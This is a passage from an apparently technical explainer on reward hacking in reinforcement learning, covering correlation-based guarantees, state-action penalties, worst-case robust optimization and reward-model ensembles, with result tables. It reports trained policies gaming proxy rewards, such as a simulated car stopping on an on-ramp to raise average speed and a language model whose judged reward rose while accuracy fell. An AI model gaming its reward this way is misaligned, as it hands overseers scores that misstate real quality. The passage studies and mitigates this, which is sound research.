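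For language models, this makes it important to measure r within prompts. In Landesberg's data, only 26% of the variance in scores was within prompts. Training cannot change which prompts users send, so the correlation of h with the pooled scores is at most √0.26, or 0.51. The square of that maximum plus the square of the pooled r, 0.47, is only 0.48, so the theorem could never guarantee an improvement. If the developer first subtracts each prompt's average from both rewards, the correlation with h can reach one. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any r below one, there are cases where a policy improves both rewards but the bound is never positive. Their examples also include variation between starting situations that no policy can change.

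### Penalizing the states a policy reaches

The usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning compares the actions that two policies take in the same situation. Over many steps, small differences in action can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time eventually moved blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty in a broad class of penalties based only on actions can rule this out. They instead penalize the difference in how often the two policies reach each combination of state and action. They estimate this difference with a second network trained to tell the two policies' behavior apart.

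The two penalties are the same for a language model that answers a single prompt, because the state is the prompt and the action is the whole answer. They will differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, with the best penalty weight for each method.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
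|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, every proxy led to reward hacking. In traffic, where the proxy was average speed, the trained car stopped on the on-ramp so cars on the highway could keep moving. Penalizing states made the largest difference for insulin and tomatoes. For the pandemic, a KL penalty on states did best, at −10.24, so the benefit there did not come from χ².

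The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward model had 70 million, and the reward model that supplied the true reward had 8 billion. The difference between 16.81 and 16.94 is small, but χ² was more reliable. It beat the reference policy at penalty weights spanning a factor of 100, while KL did so at only two neighboring settings. When GPT-4o mini compared the answers with the reference policy's, the five χ² runs won 52% to 54% of the time. The KL runs' win rates ranged from 12% to 54% because one of them had hacked the reward. These comparisons use the true reward to choose the penalty weight, which a developer normally cannot do.

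### Training against the worst reward consistent with r

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, treat the true reward as unknown. They consider every reward R that has a given mean and variance under the reference policy and a correlation of r with the proxy, and solve

max over π of min over R of Eπ[R].

The inner problem has an exact solution. With g = Eπ[Ũ], the worst reward in standard units is

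R*(y) = r·Ũ(y) − √(1 − r²)·(h(y) − 1 − g·Ũ(y))/√(χ² − g²).

The bracket is the part of h that a straight line in the score does not explain. The worst case thus assumes that an answer is bad if training has made it more common than such a line would predict. Averaging R* over the policy's answers gives the objective

r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²).

This improves on the Cauchy–Schwarz bound above by using the fact that W is uncorrelated with the score. No better bound is possible from r, g and χ² alone. It is positive in exactly the same cases as the earlier theorem's bound, and larger in those cases. In the sky example it selects 82% B and 18% C, with an average utility of 2.47.

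Liu and colleagues compared their method with the earlier one in the same five environments. The last two columns give the average reward under R*, in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. These averages exclude states that the reference policy never reached, where the reward could be arbitrarily low.

| Environment | True reward: reference policy | True reward: earlier method | True reward: robust method | Worst case: earlier method | Worst case: robust method |
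|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The robust method improved the worst case in every environment. It lost about a third of the true gain for the language model and about a quarter for traffic and tomatoes, but it also did better on the true reward for the pandemic and insulin. Every worst case was still below zero, so r alone did not guarantee that any of these policies improved on the reference policy.

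Some of the improvement came from longer training of the network that estimates h. With that change alone, the earlier method's worst case for insulin rose from −27.5 to −8.8. The longer training raised the total time for insulin from about 7 hours to 37. With a language model, a developer can skip this training and calculate h directly from the model's probabilities.

The results also depended heavily on the chosen r. In traffic, the robust method beat the reference policy at r = 0.3 and r = 0.4 but did worse than it at the other seven values tried. Liu and colleagues chose the r with the best worst-case result, but this does not show that the chosen r is close to the true correlation. A variant of the method restricts the possible rewards to weighted sums of known features, such as infections and lockdown level. It achieved a true reward of −9.9 for the pandemic, better than either method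 in the table, but the developer has to know which features matter.

### Averaging several reward models

Developers can also try to improve the proxy itself by averaging several reward models. If each of k models has error variance b, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

(k·b + k(k − 1)·ρb)/k² = b·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

As the number of judges k grows, the variance of their average error approaches ρb, not zero. In the earlier example of two judges with the same length bonus, b is 1 and ρ is 0.5. The variance is 0.75 with two judges and 0.6 with five, and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.5. Removing the length bonus requires correcting for length.

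Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of judges, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). In their tests, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a ρ of about 0.56, so even an unlimited number of similar models would count as only 1.8 independent ones.

Averaging reward models can make optimization more harmful. In the earlier normal case with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, optimizing against one reward model lowers utility by 1.41 at 8 nats. If several models' errors depend on quality in the same way and differ only in independent noise, averaging the models leaves the covariance c unchanged but reduces the noise, which had been making the optimization less effective. With five models the loss is 2.58, and it approaches 4.00 as the number of models grows.

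Disagreement among the models does not reveal the error they share. Adding a quantity to every answer's true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Afrin and Shihab use this argument to prove that scores alone cannot identify shared error. Penalizing disagreement therefore cannot remove it.

In experiments, ensembles usually help somewhat. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles reduced overoptimization both in training and in choosing among sampled answers. Ensembles worked better when their models differed from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But some kinds of reward hacking survived because every model in the ensemble made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged another model's solutions to grade-school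 math problems. The combined reward was smoother than a single judge's, but late in training it kept rising while accuracy fell.

Afrin and Shihab had five reward models choose among 32 answers to similar problems. Choosing by the models' average score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the test prompts, 2.8 points more than a single model on average. Perfect choices would have reached 36.7%. Taking the lowest score, penalizing disagreement or weighting the models by their error covariances did not reliably beat the plain average. In the language model test by Liu and colleagues, averaging five small reward models raised the true reward only from 15.97 to 16.12. Both penalty methods raised it more with a single reward model.

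### How loose the bounds are

Guarantees based on r weaken quickly as optimization gets stronger. For best-of-n sampling without ties, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If the scores are normally distributed, the smallest r that guarantees an improvement is as follows.

| n | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest r | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

Landesberg's judge had a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, too low for a guarantee at n = 4, although choosing the best of four did improve the answers.

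For a tilted policy with normal scores, χ² is exp(2·KL) − 1, or about 8.9 million at 8 nats. For classical error with a = b = 1, the sub-Gaussian bound guarantees a gain, but the bound from r allows a loss of about 2,100 standard deviations at that KL.

Bounds that use the error variance directly can also be uninformative when labels are scarce. Afrin and Shihab tested a bound for ensembles that does not assume normality. With 80 pairs of answers, the estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. They calculate that a useful bound would require about 100,000 pairs.

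With 400 independent labels and an estimate of 0.27, the 95% interval for r runs from about 0.18 to 0.36. Noise in the labels lowers the estimate, which makes training more cautious than necessary. The estimate can also be too high if the sample misses rare answers. In the example where W is −1,000 for one answer in a million, 400 labels would almost certainly miss that answer, and the estimated correlation would be close to one whatever the true r.

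The correlation also describes only the reference policy's answers. A developer who trains in several rounds, using each trained policy as the next reference, has to measure r again each time. In the sky example, the correlation between score and quality is +0.65 before training and −0.83 under the tilted policy at η = 2.
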